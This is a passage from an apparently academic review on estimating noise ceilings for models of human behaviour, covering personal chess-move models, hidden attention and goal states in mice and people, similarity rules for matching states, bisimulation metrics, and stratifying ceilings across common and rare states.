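Other studies gave the network the player's identity directly. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, continued training Maia on the games of one person at a time. They compared each personal model with the original Maia network closest to that player's rating:

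| Games by the player | Accuracy of rating-level model | Accuracy of personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Telling the predictor who the player is can't lower the noise ceiling, so the drop in the first row must come from the model. The researchers suspect that the model overfit. An individual ceiling estimated from too little data per person can therefore come out lower than the population ceiling.

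Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) needed far less data in *Learning to Imitate with Less* because their network first learned from many frequent players and then adjusted only a short numerical profile for each new one. With 20 games from a new player, accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 51.5% for a model given only the player's rating. Log loss, converted from their perplexity figures, was 0.05 nats per move lower.

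With about 2,500 games per player, a version of this method lowered log loss by 0.07 nats for players rated up to 1600 and by 0.04 for those above 2000. Accuracy for the weaker group rose from 50.1% to 52.3%. Some of the apparent inconsistency among weaker players therefore seems to be differences between them. These models received no history, though, so this gain may partly overlap with the one Monroe and colleagues found.

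Mistakes also differ between people. Given 100 games by one of 400 players, McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified the player 98.3% of the time by checking which personal model predicted the moves best. Using only serious mistakes, they were right 98.9% of the time. Even so, knowing the player's identity may improve the prediction of any single move only slightly. Picking one player out of 400 takes about 6 nats, and 100 games contain roughly 4,000 moves by that player, so 0.0015 nats per move could be enough. The gains in move-prediction accuracy are much better evidence of how much identity helps.

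### Attention, goals and fatigue

Unlike a person's identity, their attention changes during a trajectory. Suppose someone chooses the usual one of two actions 95% of the time when attentive and 50% of the time when distracted, and is distracted half the time. A predictor that isn't told about attention sees the usual action 72.5% of the time, which gives a conditional entropy of 0.59 nats. Telling it when the person is distracted lowers the entropy to 0.45 nats. The accuracy ceiling stays at 72.5% because the usual action is always at least as likely as the other one. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move accuracy for a related reason, that it misses the natural variability of human decisions.

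How much of those 0.14 nats a predictor can recover from history depends on how long distraction lasts. The predictor can't infer distraction from past actions if it comes and goes independently at every step, but if it lasts for hundreds of steps, the predictor can detect it from a run of unusual actions.

Mice keep to one strategy for many trials at a time. *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) reports on 37 mice that turned a wheel to indicate which side of a screen a pattern was on. The researchers fitted a model with three hidden states: an engaged state, in which the mouse followed the pattern, and two biased states, in which it favoured one side. A typical mouse stayed engaged for about 24 trials at a time and biased for 12 or 13. One mouse was correct on 90% of trials when engaged and on about 60% otherwise.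 A model with a single strategy predicted choices with an average accuracy of 78%, and the three-state model was 4.2 percentage points more accurate.

The evidence for people is weaker. Ashwood and colleagues also analysed 27 people judging the movement of dots. A model with hidden states described 24 of them better than one with independent lapses, but the average gain was only 0.009 nats per trial. *Dynamic noise estimation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) allowed for lasting spells of random choice in four human and animal datasets. The median improvement in fit ranged from 0.16% to 1.21%, although it was much larger for some individuals. Its model includes constant noise as a special case, so the fit could not have got worse. Attention may matter more on a two-hour drive than in a laboratory task, but these studies don't test that.

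Researchers can also measure a hidden state and give it to the predictor. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* does this for arousal in mice that ranged from drowsy to highly aroused. *Latent brain state dynamics distinguish behavioral variability, impaired decision-making, and inattention* identifies a pattern of brain activity that predicts how variable participants' responses are. It also distinguishes lasting traits, such as impulsiveness, from passing states, such as fatigue. A predictor that receives only a person's name can learn that person's traits but not when the states occur.

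Goals change within a trajectory too. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, analysed ten thirsty mice in a dark maze where water was available at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse at a junction might be heading for the water or have just drunk. The researchers fitted three reward functions, which they interpreted as seeking water, going home and exploring. They also fitted a network that estimated which one applied at each step. The model's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method.

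That score can't serve as a noise ceiling, because the network that estimates the goal also receives the current action. With one goal for each possible action, the network could output the "go left" goal whenever the mouse went left, and score perfectly without forecasting anything. A valid version would estimate the goal from only the earlier steps and the current state.

Fatigue is harder to identify. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation (2023)* uses the label "tired" for a reward function that leads mice back to the maze entrance, but this is an interpretation of their route rather than a measurement of fatigue. Ashwood and colleagues looked for fatigue towards the end of sessions and found no consistent pattern. They did find a warm-up period in a second group of mice, which engaged little in the first 50 trials, so the trial number would be a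 useful input for predicting those mice.

### Learning between attempts

A player opens the left door, falls into a pit, restarts the level and opens the right door. From the screen alone, the two doors look equally likely, but a predictor that also receives the history may be able to predict the second choice with certainty.

Learning can sometimes be detected from the repeats. With K possible actions, the agreement rate for independent decisions, Σ p(a)², is at least 1/K. If people's first and second choices agree clearly less often than that, as they would if everyone tried the other door the second time, random inconsistency can't explain it. Agreement above 1/K doesn't rule out learning, because people may learn in only some situations.

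A context that includes a person's full history can never recur for that person, because the history at the second visit includes the first visit. Repeats can therefore measure a ceiling with history only if some summary T of the past is adequate, meaning that H(A|S,T) equals the conditional entropy given the state and the full history. In the door example, a list of the doors the player has tried might be enough. If T leaves out something that matters, some learning still counts as noise, and if T is too detailed, there are no repeats left to count.

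The right summary of a person's history may need to include information from many steps back. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent whose chance of abandoning its goal rose by 15 percentage points with each barrier it hit, up to 90%. A predictor could work out that chance from the number of barriers since the agent last changed its goal, but not from the last two or three steps alone. With real people, a researcher can test a summary by training one flexible predictor on it and another on the full history. If the second predicts clearly better, the summary leaves out useful information. If they do equally well, the summary may be adequate, or the second predictor may have failed to use the extra information.

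### Matching the ceiling to the reward model

Defenders of a single benchmark can accept all of this and reply that a ceiling is well defined once the inputs are fixed. For a given group of people and mix of situations, H(A|S) has a single value. The driver who turns right at weekends has a state-only accuracy ceiling of 71%, and discovering where her parents live would not change that ceiling.

The ceiling for judging a reward model should then use the inputs that the reward model receives. Suppose a reward model receives only the state, while a network also receives Z. If D is each model's average divergence from the true probabilities given its own inputs, then

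reward model's loss − network's loss = I(A;Z|S) + D(reward model) − D(network)

The first term is the value of the extra input, and no improvement to the reward function can remove it while the model receives only the state. Suppose the reward model's loss is 0.90 nats and a network with history has a loss of 0.70. If a second network, trained on the state alone, reaches 0.75, then a better model with the same inputs as the reward model could lower the loss by at least 0.15 nats. The remaining 0.05 may reflect the value of history or a difference in how well the two networks learned.

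But giving the ceiling the same inputs as the model can make a poor model look good. If a researcher leaves the cars out of the description of a road crossing, the ceiling falls, just as it does when a similarity rule omits a relevant variable. A reward model based only on the pedestrian's position might then score close to 100% of the ceiling while explaining very little about how people cross roads. Researchers can use the matched ceiling to test how well the model uses its inputs, but they need ceilings with richer inputs to test whether those inputs were a sensible choice.

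Three ceilings are worth reporting for most trajectory datasets:

| Inputs | Question it answers | Reward model it suits |
|---|---|---|
| State only | How well could one fixed rule predict everyone? | One reward shared by the whole group |
| State and history | How well could someone who has watched so far predict the next action? | A reward that changes with goals, fatigue or learning |
| State and identity | How consistent is each person if the past is ignored? | A separate reward for each person |

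The state-only ceiling is the population ceiling, which researchers can approximate from shared scenes by leaving out one person at a time. If it is low and the individual ceiling is high, people differ but are each consistent, so fitting personal rewards should help. If both are low and giving the predictor history raises them, the low ceilings are more likely due to plans, learning or lasting states. If none of these inputs raises the ceiling, people may be inconsistent, or the cause may be something nobody recorded.

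All three estimates should use the same test steps. The individual ceiling also requires other trajectories from the people in the test set, because a person's name doesn't improve predictions unless the predictor has data on how that person behaves.

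## How the choice of similarity raises or lowers the estimated ceiling

Even when the predictor's inputs are fixed, a ceiling estimated from matched states depends on the similarity rule. A bad rule can put the estimate anywhere between chance and perfect prediction, which is the main reason people distrust matching.

In a simple example, drivers approach a junction behind another car. They brake with probability 0.9 if the car ahead brakes and 0.1 if it doesn't. The two cases are equally common, and the recorded state includes whether the car ahead is braking. The best possible model predicts the more likely action and is right 90% of the time. The conditional entropy of the action given the state is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325 nats. A good similarity rule should recover both the 90% accuracy and the entropy.

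### Errors that lower the ceiling

Suppose the researcher matches states on the driver's own speed and position and ignores the car ahead. A large group of near-duplicates then contains both cases in equal numbers, so half the drivers in it brake. The estimated accuracy ceiling falls to 0.50 and the estimated entropy rises to 0.693 nats, the same values as if each driver braked at random with probability 0.5.

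To test for a missing variable, a researcher can split the matched pairs by whether they also agree on that variable. Two drivers act alike with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 if their lead cars did the same thing, and 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if their lead cars did different things. If the car ahead didn't matter, the two rates would be equal. A researcher testing all 113 measurements in the road-crossing task should expect five or six false positives at the usual 5% significance level, so each positive result needs confirmation on other trajectories.

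A similarity rule can include the right variable and still be too coarse. Suppose the data give the lead car's deceleration as a number, and the cut-off is so wide that 20% of the drivers in a typical group belong to the other case. In groups where most lead cars braked, the share of drivers braking is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and in the remaining groups it is 0.26. The estimated accuracy ceiling is then 0.74 and the entropy is 0.573 nats. One can test for this problem by narrowing the cut-off and checking whether the estimated ceiling rises.

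Matching on the features of the fitted reward model is more dangerous, because it hides that model's failures. Researchers may choose these features because there are usually few of them and they are already believed to matter. Suppose the reward depends only on speed and lane position, and the fitted model brakes half the time whatever the car ahead does. Its log loss is 0.693 nats per decision, and matching on speed and lane position gives an entropy of 0.693 too. The model therefore appears to have reached the ceiling, although its loss could be 0.368 nats per decision lower. In Christensen's terms for near-replicates, the misfit lies entirely within the clusters, where it looks like pure error.

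The same rule can also set the ceiling below the model's own score. A reward model that penalises only collisions gives the same immediate reward in both cases, since no collision has happened yet. By planning ahead, the model can still brake behind a braking car and so score 0.90, above the estimated ceiling of 0.50. Researchers should therefore match on the full state, or on features they choose independently of the model they are testing.

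### Errors that raise the ceiling

Counting neighbouring frames of one trajectory as independent raises the estimated ceiling. If each driver in the example holds a decision for ten frames, every frame can be matched with another from the same decision, and the estimate is then an accuracy ceiling of 1.00 and an entropy of 0. If only half the pairs come from the same decision, agreement still rises from 0.82 to 0.91, and the two-choice formula gives a ceiling of 0.95.

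Random splits cause the same problem in activity recognition, where programs learn to identify activities such as walking or sitting from motion sensor data. *Too Good To Be True* (2023) points out that during a long walk, even non-overlapping stretches of a recording are very similar. *Description of Structural Biases and Associated Data in Sensor-Rich Environments* (2021) groups adjacent frames into longer segments, for example 20 frames long, before splitting the data. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (2019) keeps all of one person's data on the same side of the split.

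Tiny clusters also raise the ceiling, through the plug-in bias that affects any context with few decisions. The table shows the average estimates for the braking example:

| Decisions per cluster | Correct matching: accuracy | Correct matching: entropy | Ignoring the car ahead: accuracy | Ignoring the car ahead: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.347 |
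| 5 | 0.90 | 0.219 | 0.69 | 0.577 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.267 | 0.62 | 0.640 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

Correct matching in pairs gives almost the right accuracy, but the entropy is far too low, at 0.125 nats instead of 0.325. Matching in pairs without considering the car ahead gives 0.347 nats, which is close to the true value only because two errors cancel. Leaving out the car ahead adds 0.368 nats, and using pairs subtracts 0.347. A researcher who knew the true entropy might therefore conclude that it is better to leave out the car ahead.

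The accuracy ceiling of 0.75 doesn't reveal the mistake either, because drivers who were fully predictable in half of all situations and tossed a coin in the rest would give the same ceiling and the same entropy of 0.347 nats. The mistake becomes apparent with larger clusters, as the entropy rises to 0.577 nats with five decisions per cluster.

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, study the same bias in image labels. They estimate the lowest possible error from the share of people who choose the less popular label, and prove that the estimate is generally biased when that share is calculated from a few labels per image. They prove that the bias disappears if the researcher knows which label is more likely for each image. For trajectories, a researcher could use one set of drivers to find the more likely action in each cluster,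 then count how often other drivers choose a different one. In the braking example, this gives an average error of 0.10 even with two decisions per cluster.

Matching on something that happened after the decision also inflates the ceiling. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard's brake light is visible. The program can predict braking from the light alone, and it may do well even on held-out recordings. According to *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), the probability of braking given that the light is on is close to 1, but switching the light on by hand would not change the probability of braking. Similarly, if a similarity rule included the driver's own brake light, near-duplicates would always share the action, and the estimated accuracy ceiling would be 1.00.

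Whether this is a mistake depends on when the driver braked. If the light is on because of braking in an earlier frame, it is part of the history, and a predictor that receives the history may use it. The resulting ceiling is real, but it mostly measures persistence. If the driver makes one decision every ten frames, a predictor that repeats the last action is right at least 90% of the time. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes imitators that learn to repeat the last action. In studies of where people go next, the limit on accuracy was above 90% when staying put counted as a correct prediction. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) reports a limit of about 71% for actual movements.

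If the light came on because of the decision that the researcher wants to predict, it is an outcome and should not be part of the rule. The gap between the decision and the light may be a single frame, so the researcher should recompute the estimate with every input taken from just before the decision. Outcomes can also enter through data cleaning. Maier and colleagues warn that some filters spread information across time points. For example, a car's recorded position may partly reflect later braking if the software smoothed it using later readings.

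Finally, a researcher can inflate the ceiling by trying many rules and keeping the one with the highest agreement. Suppose 20 rules are all correct, and each produces its own 50 pairs. True agreement is 0.82 for every rule, but the highest observed agreement will be about 0.92 by chance, which the two-choice formula converts to a ceiling of 0.96.

Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, measured how much a similar practice harms estimates. For each of several estimators, they chose the settings that gave the lowest error on unaltered data, then checked the estimates as they added known amounts of noise. With settings chosen this way, the simple nearest-neighbour bound performed almost as well as with its best settings. One density-based estimator did as badly on three image datasets as a constant estimate of perfect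 predictability.

### What each rule assumes

The ideal rule would treat two states as the same whenever people have the same action probabilities in both. In the braking example, it would form two groups. Nobody can apply this rule without knowing the probabilities, so every practical rule is a guess about which states share them.

Raw distance gives every measurement equal weight once they are all on the same scale. This works badly when people respond to only a few of them. Suppose the brake light of the car ahead is one of 113 measurements, and the other 112 vary independently along bell curves. A mismatch on the light adds 4 to the squared distance between two states, while the other measurements together add an average of 224. Among 100,000 such states, nearly 30% of nearest neighbours would differ on the light, and agreement would fall from 0.82 to about 0.64.

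Hand-chosen features depend on the researcher knowing what people respond to. They need no training data, so they can't memorise noise, but leaving out anything people respond to lowers the estimated ceiling. For example, if the features include only the cars' positions, two drivers can be treated as being in the same situation when only one of them can see a cyclist, and the resulting difference in their driving is counted as noise.

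With learned embeddings, a neural network determines which states count as similar. The researcher trains the network to predict actions, then measures the distance between states using the numbers in one of its inner layers as coordinates. *BER-PEF* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared this with raw distance on records of people's movements. The researchers replaced increasing shares of the next locations with random ones, calculated the range that had to contain the accuracy ceiling at each noise level, and measured how far the estimates fell outside it. On the GPS tracks in GeoLife, the best nearest-neighbour method had a combined error of 0.237 with raw trajectories and about 0.07 with either of two learned embeddings. On taxi trajectories, the error fell from 0.075 to 0.046 with one embedding and 0.034 with the other.

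An embedding calculated from the state can't contain more information than the state does, so with unlimited data it could only lower the ceiling or leave it unchanged. In practice it helps because it brings useful matches much closer together. Renggli and colleagues found that every estimator they tried needed some such transformation on real data.

If the network failed to learn that drivers respond to the car ahead, its embedding may mix states in which that car is behaving differently. Matching on the embedding can't separate these states, so drivers' different responses look like noise and the estimated ceiling is too low. The estimate is too high if the network memorised its training data, because it then places states close together when their recorded actions happened to agree.

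### Bisimulation, and why it is circular here

Reinforcement learning has its own definition of similar states. Two states are bisimilar if each action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. Real data hardly ever satisfy this, because transition probabilities estimated from data are very unlikely to match exactly, as *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes. That paper credits Ferns, Panangaden and Precup with replacing the yes-or-no relation with a distance in 2004. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the distance has the form

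d(s, s′) = max over a of [ c_R |r(s,a) − r(s′,a)| + c_T W(s, s′, a) ]

Here r is the reward, and c_R and c_T are weights. W is the least total movement needed to turn one state's next-state probabilities into the other's, where each move counts as the probability moved times the distance d between the two states it moves between. This puts d on both sides of the formula, so a computer has to apply it repeatedly until the distances settle. A variant in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) follows a single policy instead of taking the worst case over actions. Under either version, two states can look completely different and still be close.

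In the braking example, let a collision have a reward of −10 and everything else a reward of 0, with c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.9. Suppose that the episode ends after one decision and that only driving on behind a braking car can cause a collision, which it does 20% of the time. The distance between the collision and the safe ending is 10. Driving on behind the braking car moves 0.2 of the probability from the safe ending to the collision, so W is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the distance between the two starting states is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

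This rule works very well when the reward is correct. The distance limits how much the best achievable total reward can differ between two states, a result that *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes to Ferns and colleagues. It also limits differences in behaviour under the exponential choice rule that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes. With c_R = 1 and c_T equal to the discount on future rewards, the total reward from any action differs between the two states by at most their distance d. The action's exponential weight then changes by a factor of at most e^d, and so does the sum of all the weights, so the action's probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2d). When d is 0.05, that factor is about 1.11.

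But the correct reward is what the researcher is trying to infer. Suppose the fitted reward gives collisions a value of 0. Both starting states are then at distance 0, so the rule pools them and the estimated ceiling is 0.50. A model with that reward is indifferent between braking and driving on, so it brakes half the time and seems to fit perfectly. With a fitted reward that penalises collisions, the rule separates the two states and the ceiling is 0.90. Candidate rewards would therefore be judged against different ceilings, and the worst candidate would have the lowest ceiling to reach.

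The circularity disappears if the reward comes from outside the model, as when an experimenter pays people for points. The rule then assumes that people care only about the points. Researchers can also leave rewards out and compare states by where each action leads, measured in recorded positions and speeds. Whichever rule they choose, they should use the same one for every reward model they compare.

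### Choosing and checking a rule

The first step is to exclude neighbours in time. Theiler proposed the standard method in 1986 for measuring the dimension of chaotic systems. It excludes any pair of points recorded less than a fixed time apart, a minimum gap now called the Theiler window. *Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales* (2026) uses a one-hour window on weather readings taken every 15 minutes.

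*Evidence for chaotic behaviour in pulsar spin-down rates* (2012) explains that too short a window leaves in pairs that are similar only because they are close in time, while too long a window wastes data. *NoLiTiA* (2021), a toolbox for analysing time series, suggests a window twice as long as readings take to become uncorrelated. *Revisiting Evidence of Chaos in X-ray Light Curves* (2016) quotes advice "to be very generous" and notes that a sound estimate of dimension soon stops changing as the window grows. Researchers can apply the same test to a noise ceiling. In the braking example, the estimate would fall until the window covered ten frames, then stay at 0.90.

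With many trajectories, it is simpler to exclude all pairs that come from the same trajectory. The window is most useful when each person contributes a single long recording and the researcher wants a ceiling for each person. The researcher may also need to exclude pairs of drivers who were in the same traffic at the same moment, because an unrecorded siren could make them brake together.

Next, the researcher divides the trajectories into three sets, one for training any embedding, one for choosing the rule and its cut-off, and one for the final estimate. If the sets have to come from the same long recording, Maier and colleagues recommend using continuous blocks separated by unused gaps that last longer than the correlation in the data. On the second set, the researcher can choose the rule under which matched pairs agree most often, because a poor match can only lower the expected agreement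 if the pairs are independent and the rule uses no later outcomes. The winning rule's agreement rate on that set may partly reflect luck, so the final estimate comes from the third set.

The third step is to plot the estimate against the cut-off. If the rule includes the car ahead's deceleration, agreement might be 0.50 at a very wide cut-off, where half the pairs mix the two cases. As the cut-off narrows and the share of mixed pairs falls to 30%, 10% and then zero, agreement would rise to 0.63, 0.76 and 0.82. If the curve levels off, closer matches would probably change the estimate little. But a rule that omits the car ahead also gives a flat curve, at 0.50, so the researcher should plot several rules that use different variables.

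The estimated ceiling also needs to be plotted against the number of neighbours. Renggli and colleagues varied that number on a set of small photographs, using a scale on which an estimator that always reports perfect predictability scores 1. When they went from one neighbour to nine, the error from ceilings that were too low fell from 0.05 to 0.01, and the error from ceilings that were too high rose from 0.00 to 0.15. They think this is because the formula for converting nearest-neighbour errors into a ceiling is much looser with more than one neighbour.

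The last step is to test the whole method on data with known noise. The easiest way is to replace a random share ρ of the real actions with actions drawn evenly from the C possible ones. Renggli and colleagues prove what this does to the lowest possible error, and in terms of the accuracy ceiling M their result is

new ceiling = (1 − ρ) M + ρ/C

In the braking example, randomising 40% of the actions should lower the ceiling from 0.90 to 0.74, and randomising all of them should lower it to 0.50. Plug-in estimates from pairs would give 0.75 instead of 0.50 in the fully randomised case, because tiny clusters bias the estimate. If each decision lasts ten frames, the researcher should replace the whole decision with one random action, because randomising each frame separately would remove the correlation between frames that the test is meant to reveal.

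This test can't detect a missing variable. A rule that leaves out the car ahead gives an estimate of 0.50 both before and after randomisation, as it should if drivers chose by coin toss. The test also can't detect the use of a later outcome, such as the dashboard light, because the light still shows the driver's original action and no longer matches the randomised one.

Simulated agents can expose both mistakes. The researcher writes a policy with known action probabilities, runs it in a simulator that generates the whole recording, including the dashboard light, and analyses the result in exactly the same way as the real data. The agents have to respond to the variables that people respond to. Agents that follow the fitted reward model are unsuitable because they don't respond to variables the model leaves out. A flexible predictor trained on real behaviour is a better choice, since its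 probabilities are known in every state and may depend on variables the researcher never considered.

### When a model beats the ceiling

Models often score above estimated noise ceilings. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility*, found this with three datasets of people's movements in Lyon, around Lake Geneva and in Beijing. The standard method put the maximum accuracy for predicting the next place at 0.50, 0.65 and 0.43, but their best recurrent networks scored 0.76, 0.78 and 0.70.

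The standard method estimates entropy by matching stretches of a person's sequence of places to earlier ones. Shorter matches give a higher estimate. Fano's inequality then gives the highest accuracy compatible with that entropy. For the Beijing data, which contain 3,892 places, the estimated entropy was 5.4 nats per move. By the same inequality, an accuracy of 0.70 requires an entropy of at most 3.1 nats. If the networks' scores are valid for the same sequences, the method overstated the entropy by at least 2.3 nats. Kulkarni and colleagues blame its reliance on matches often only one or two places long, which miss connections between distant parts of the record.

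The same method can also overestimate the ceiling. On check-ins in New York and Tokyo, Xu and colleagues found that its estimates averaged 0.44 above the accuracy of the best of three models. Part of that gap could be due to shortcomings in the models, but after randomisation the estimates were also outside the possible range by an average of 0.10 to 0.11. Researchers therefore can't apply a correction derived from one dataset to another.

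Agreement with existing models is weak evidence that an estimated ceiling is correct. Another method in the study by Xu and colleagues gave estimates that were, on average, within 0.011 of the accuracy of the best of the three models. But those models reached only about 38% on the New York data, and the researchers list 61.3% as the best accuracy on the original task. If the same inputs allow 61.3%, the estimated ceiling is more than 20 percentage points too low.

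When a model beats the ceiling, the researcher should first check that both numbers use the same inputs, test steps and scoring rule, and that the difference is larger than chance would produce. The model's score may also be wrong because of overfitting. Ishida and colleagues suggest that a model with less than the lowest possible error may have overfitted the test set, which happens when researchers repeatedly adjust a model to do well on the same test data. Researchers can check for this with new trajectories, because an overfitted model would do worse on them.

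If the model still scores above the ceiling, the ceiling was too low, and the model's held-out score becomes the new lower bound. Models of brain activity often beat ceilings extrapolated to unlimited participants, and Maier and colleagues suggest that the extrapolation formula may be at fault. When the ceiling is estimated from matched states, the model can help find the error. The researcher looks for near-duplicate states for which the model's predictions differ sharply, such as a 0.9 probability of braking in one and 0.1 in the other, and checks how the states differ. In the braking example, the difference would be the car ahead.

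No model will reach an inflated ceiling, so model scores won't reveal the error. If the estimated ceiling is 0.95 and the true one is 0.90, a perfect model will appear to have room for improvement, and researchers may spend years looking for a pattern that doesn't exist.

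## Whether a ceiling measured on recurring states holds for the rest of the trajectory

Even a good similarity rule gives a noise ceiling only for states that have matches, and those are not a random sample. They tend to be the starts of scenarios, common junctions, stretches of corridor and the opening moves of games. A model has to predict every step, including those in states that only one person reached. If people's consistency differs between common and rare states, a ceiling that is exactly right for the matched states is wrong for the whole trajectory.

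### Corridors and junctions

Suppose 70% of steps are in corridors, where the conditional entropy is 0.05 nats, and 30% are at junctions, where it is 1.2 nats. The average over all steps is

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.395 nats

A model with a log loss of 0.45 nats is therefore 0.055 nats above the best possible loss. A researcher with repeats only in corridors would conclude that the model misses 0.40 nats of predictable behaviour, while one with repeats only at junctions would find that it beats the ceiling by 0.75 nats, which is impossible.

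Both mistakes are easy to make, because unplanned repeats are most common where everyone has to pass, and an experimenter who restores selected moments will probably choose the interesting ones. Pooling the two kinds doesn't help if their proportions differ from those in the full trajectory. If 90% of the matched decisions come from corridors, the pooled estimate is 0.165 nats.

The remedy is to stratify, which means sorting all steps into kinds, estimating the entropy of each kind separately, and weighting each estimate by how often that kind occurs:

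H = Σ w(k) H(k)

Here H(k) is the entropy estimated from repeats of kind k, and w(k) is that kind's share of all steps in the test trajectories, matched or not. Counting the shares requires no repeats. The same formula gives the accuracy ceiling when each kind's entropy is replaced with its accuracy ceiling.

Researchers can define the kinds of state by location, by the number of sensible options, or by how uncertain a flexible predictor trained on other trajectories is about the next action. The formula assumes that, within each kind, recurring states are as noisy on average as the rest. This assumption can fail because people know common places well. For example, commuters may all pick the same lane at a junction they use daily but hesitate at an unfamiliar one with the same layout.

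A partial check is to compare states of the same kind that occur 1,000, 100 and 10 times, using ten decisions from each so that the plug-in bias is similar. If the estimated entropy doesn't change with frequency, the estimate is more plausible for states that occur once. If it rises as states become rarer, the reweighted estimate is probably too low and the ceiling too high.

### Bounds for what never recurs

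Some kinds of state may have no repeats at all. Leaving them out and rescaling the other weights amounts to assuming that they are as noisy as the average of the rest. It is safer to report a range. With K possible actions, entropy lies between 0 and ln K, so if u is the share of steps without coverage,

Σ w(k) H(k) ≤ H ≤ Σ w(k) H(k) + u ln K

where the sums include only the covered kinds. Suppose two thirds of the junction steps, or 20% of all steps, occur in traffic that never repeats, and there are five possible actions. The covered steps contribute 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.155 nats, and the others contribute at most 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.322. The average entropy is then between 0.155 and 0.477 nats.

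A flexible predictor can reduce the upper limit, because its expected held-out loss on the uncovered steps can't be lower than their entropy. If that loss is 1.3 nats, the upper limit falls to 0.155 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.415. The model with a loss of 0.45 is therefore between 0.035 and 0.295 nats per step above the lowest achievable loss. Raising the lower limit requires repeated states or an assumption about how similar states relate.

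A predictor's poor score on rare states may reflect the predictor's limits rather than erratic behavior. In *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets*, Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues (2022) grouped test trajectories by how much they overlapped with the training data. On check-ins in New York, one of the best networks had the correct next place among its top five guesses 87.5% of the time when the overlap was above 80%, and 7.6% of the time when it was below 20%. Reranking the guesses with simple regularities, such as people's preference for short trips, raised the lower figure to 10.1%, so at least some of the shortfall came from the network.

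Luca and colleagues recommend reporting familiar and novel trajectories separately. For a noise ceiling, the overlap used to separate them should exclude the place that the model has to predict. Otherwise an unpredictable detour would make a trajectory count as novel, and the novel group would look noisier than it is.

### Which chess positions recur

In chess, move sequences recur mostly in the opening. Blasius and Tönjes (2007), in *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings*, analysed 1.4 million games and found that popular sequences account for most games up to about 15 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), after which rare sequences make up the majority. In the grandmaster games used in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), by move 30 only 3.5% of sequences were still shared.

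In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) checked whether positions from 50 computer-generated games appeared in a database of over 2.7 million master games. Coverage was high at first, lowest around move 30, and rose again from about move 49. The late rise occurred because they counted every position with seven or fewer pieces as covered, since tablebases, which are complete tables of perfect play, include them all. But tablebases contain no human decisions, so they can't provide the repeated decisions needed to estimate a noise ceiling.

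Simple chess endgames do recur if the collection of human games is large enough. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) started from about 200 million online games and extracted 24.6 million decisions in positions with at most six pieces. About 6.6 million of those decisions came from the 320,000 most frequent positions, an average of 21 per position, and some positions occurred thousands of times. The paper describes the same approach as generally infeasible for the middle of the game.

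A ceiling measured on recurring chess positions would therefore describe mainly openings and simple endgames. Published accuracy scores often cover other positions. The test set used by Monroe and colleagues leaves out the first ten half-moves of each game and everything after a player's clock first falls below 30 seconds. *UniMaia* (2026) describes both exclusions as common. Comparing such a score with a ceiling measured on openings would mean comparing largely different decisions.

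### Predictability from the first move to the last

The starting position recurs in every game, but the first move isn't especially predictable. Levene and Bar-Ilan, in *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines*, list first moves from about a million human tournament games in a 2005 database. The most popular move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, was played in 44% of games, and the next in 36%. A predictor that receives only the position can therefore be at most 44% accurate, and the plug-in entropy is 1.26 nats. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) gives a similar figure for top-level play at the end of the twentieth century, 1.87 bits or 1.30 nats. For games recorded between 1400 and 1800, it gives only 0.23 nats, so the ceiling differs between periods even for a state that recurs exactly.

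Later moves are easier to predict. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, tested networks on 1.1 million positions from online games, with openings included. All the networks received the players' ratings:

| Phase | Share of positions | Accuracy from position | Accuracy with history and clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening (half-moves 0–29) | 43.7% | 44.0% | 52.5% |
| Middlegame (30–79) | 43.2% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
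| Endgame (80 onwards) | 13.0% | 54.0% | 62.5% |
| All | 100% | 47.6% | 55.2% |

The bottom row is the average of the phases weighted by their shares, as in the formula for stratified ceilings. Testing only openings would underestimate the second network's overall accuracy by almost three percentage points.

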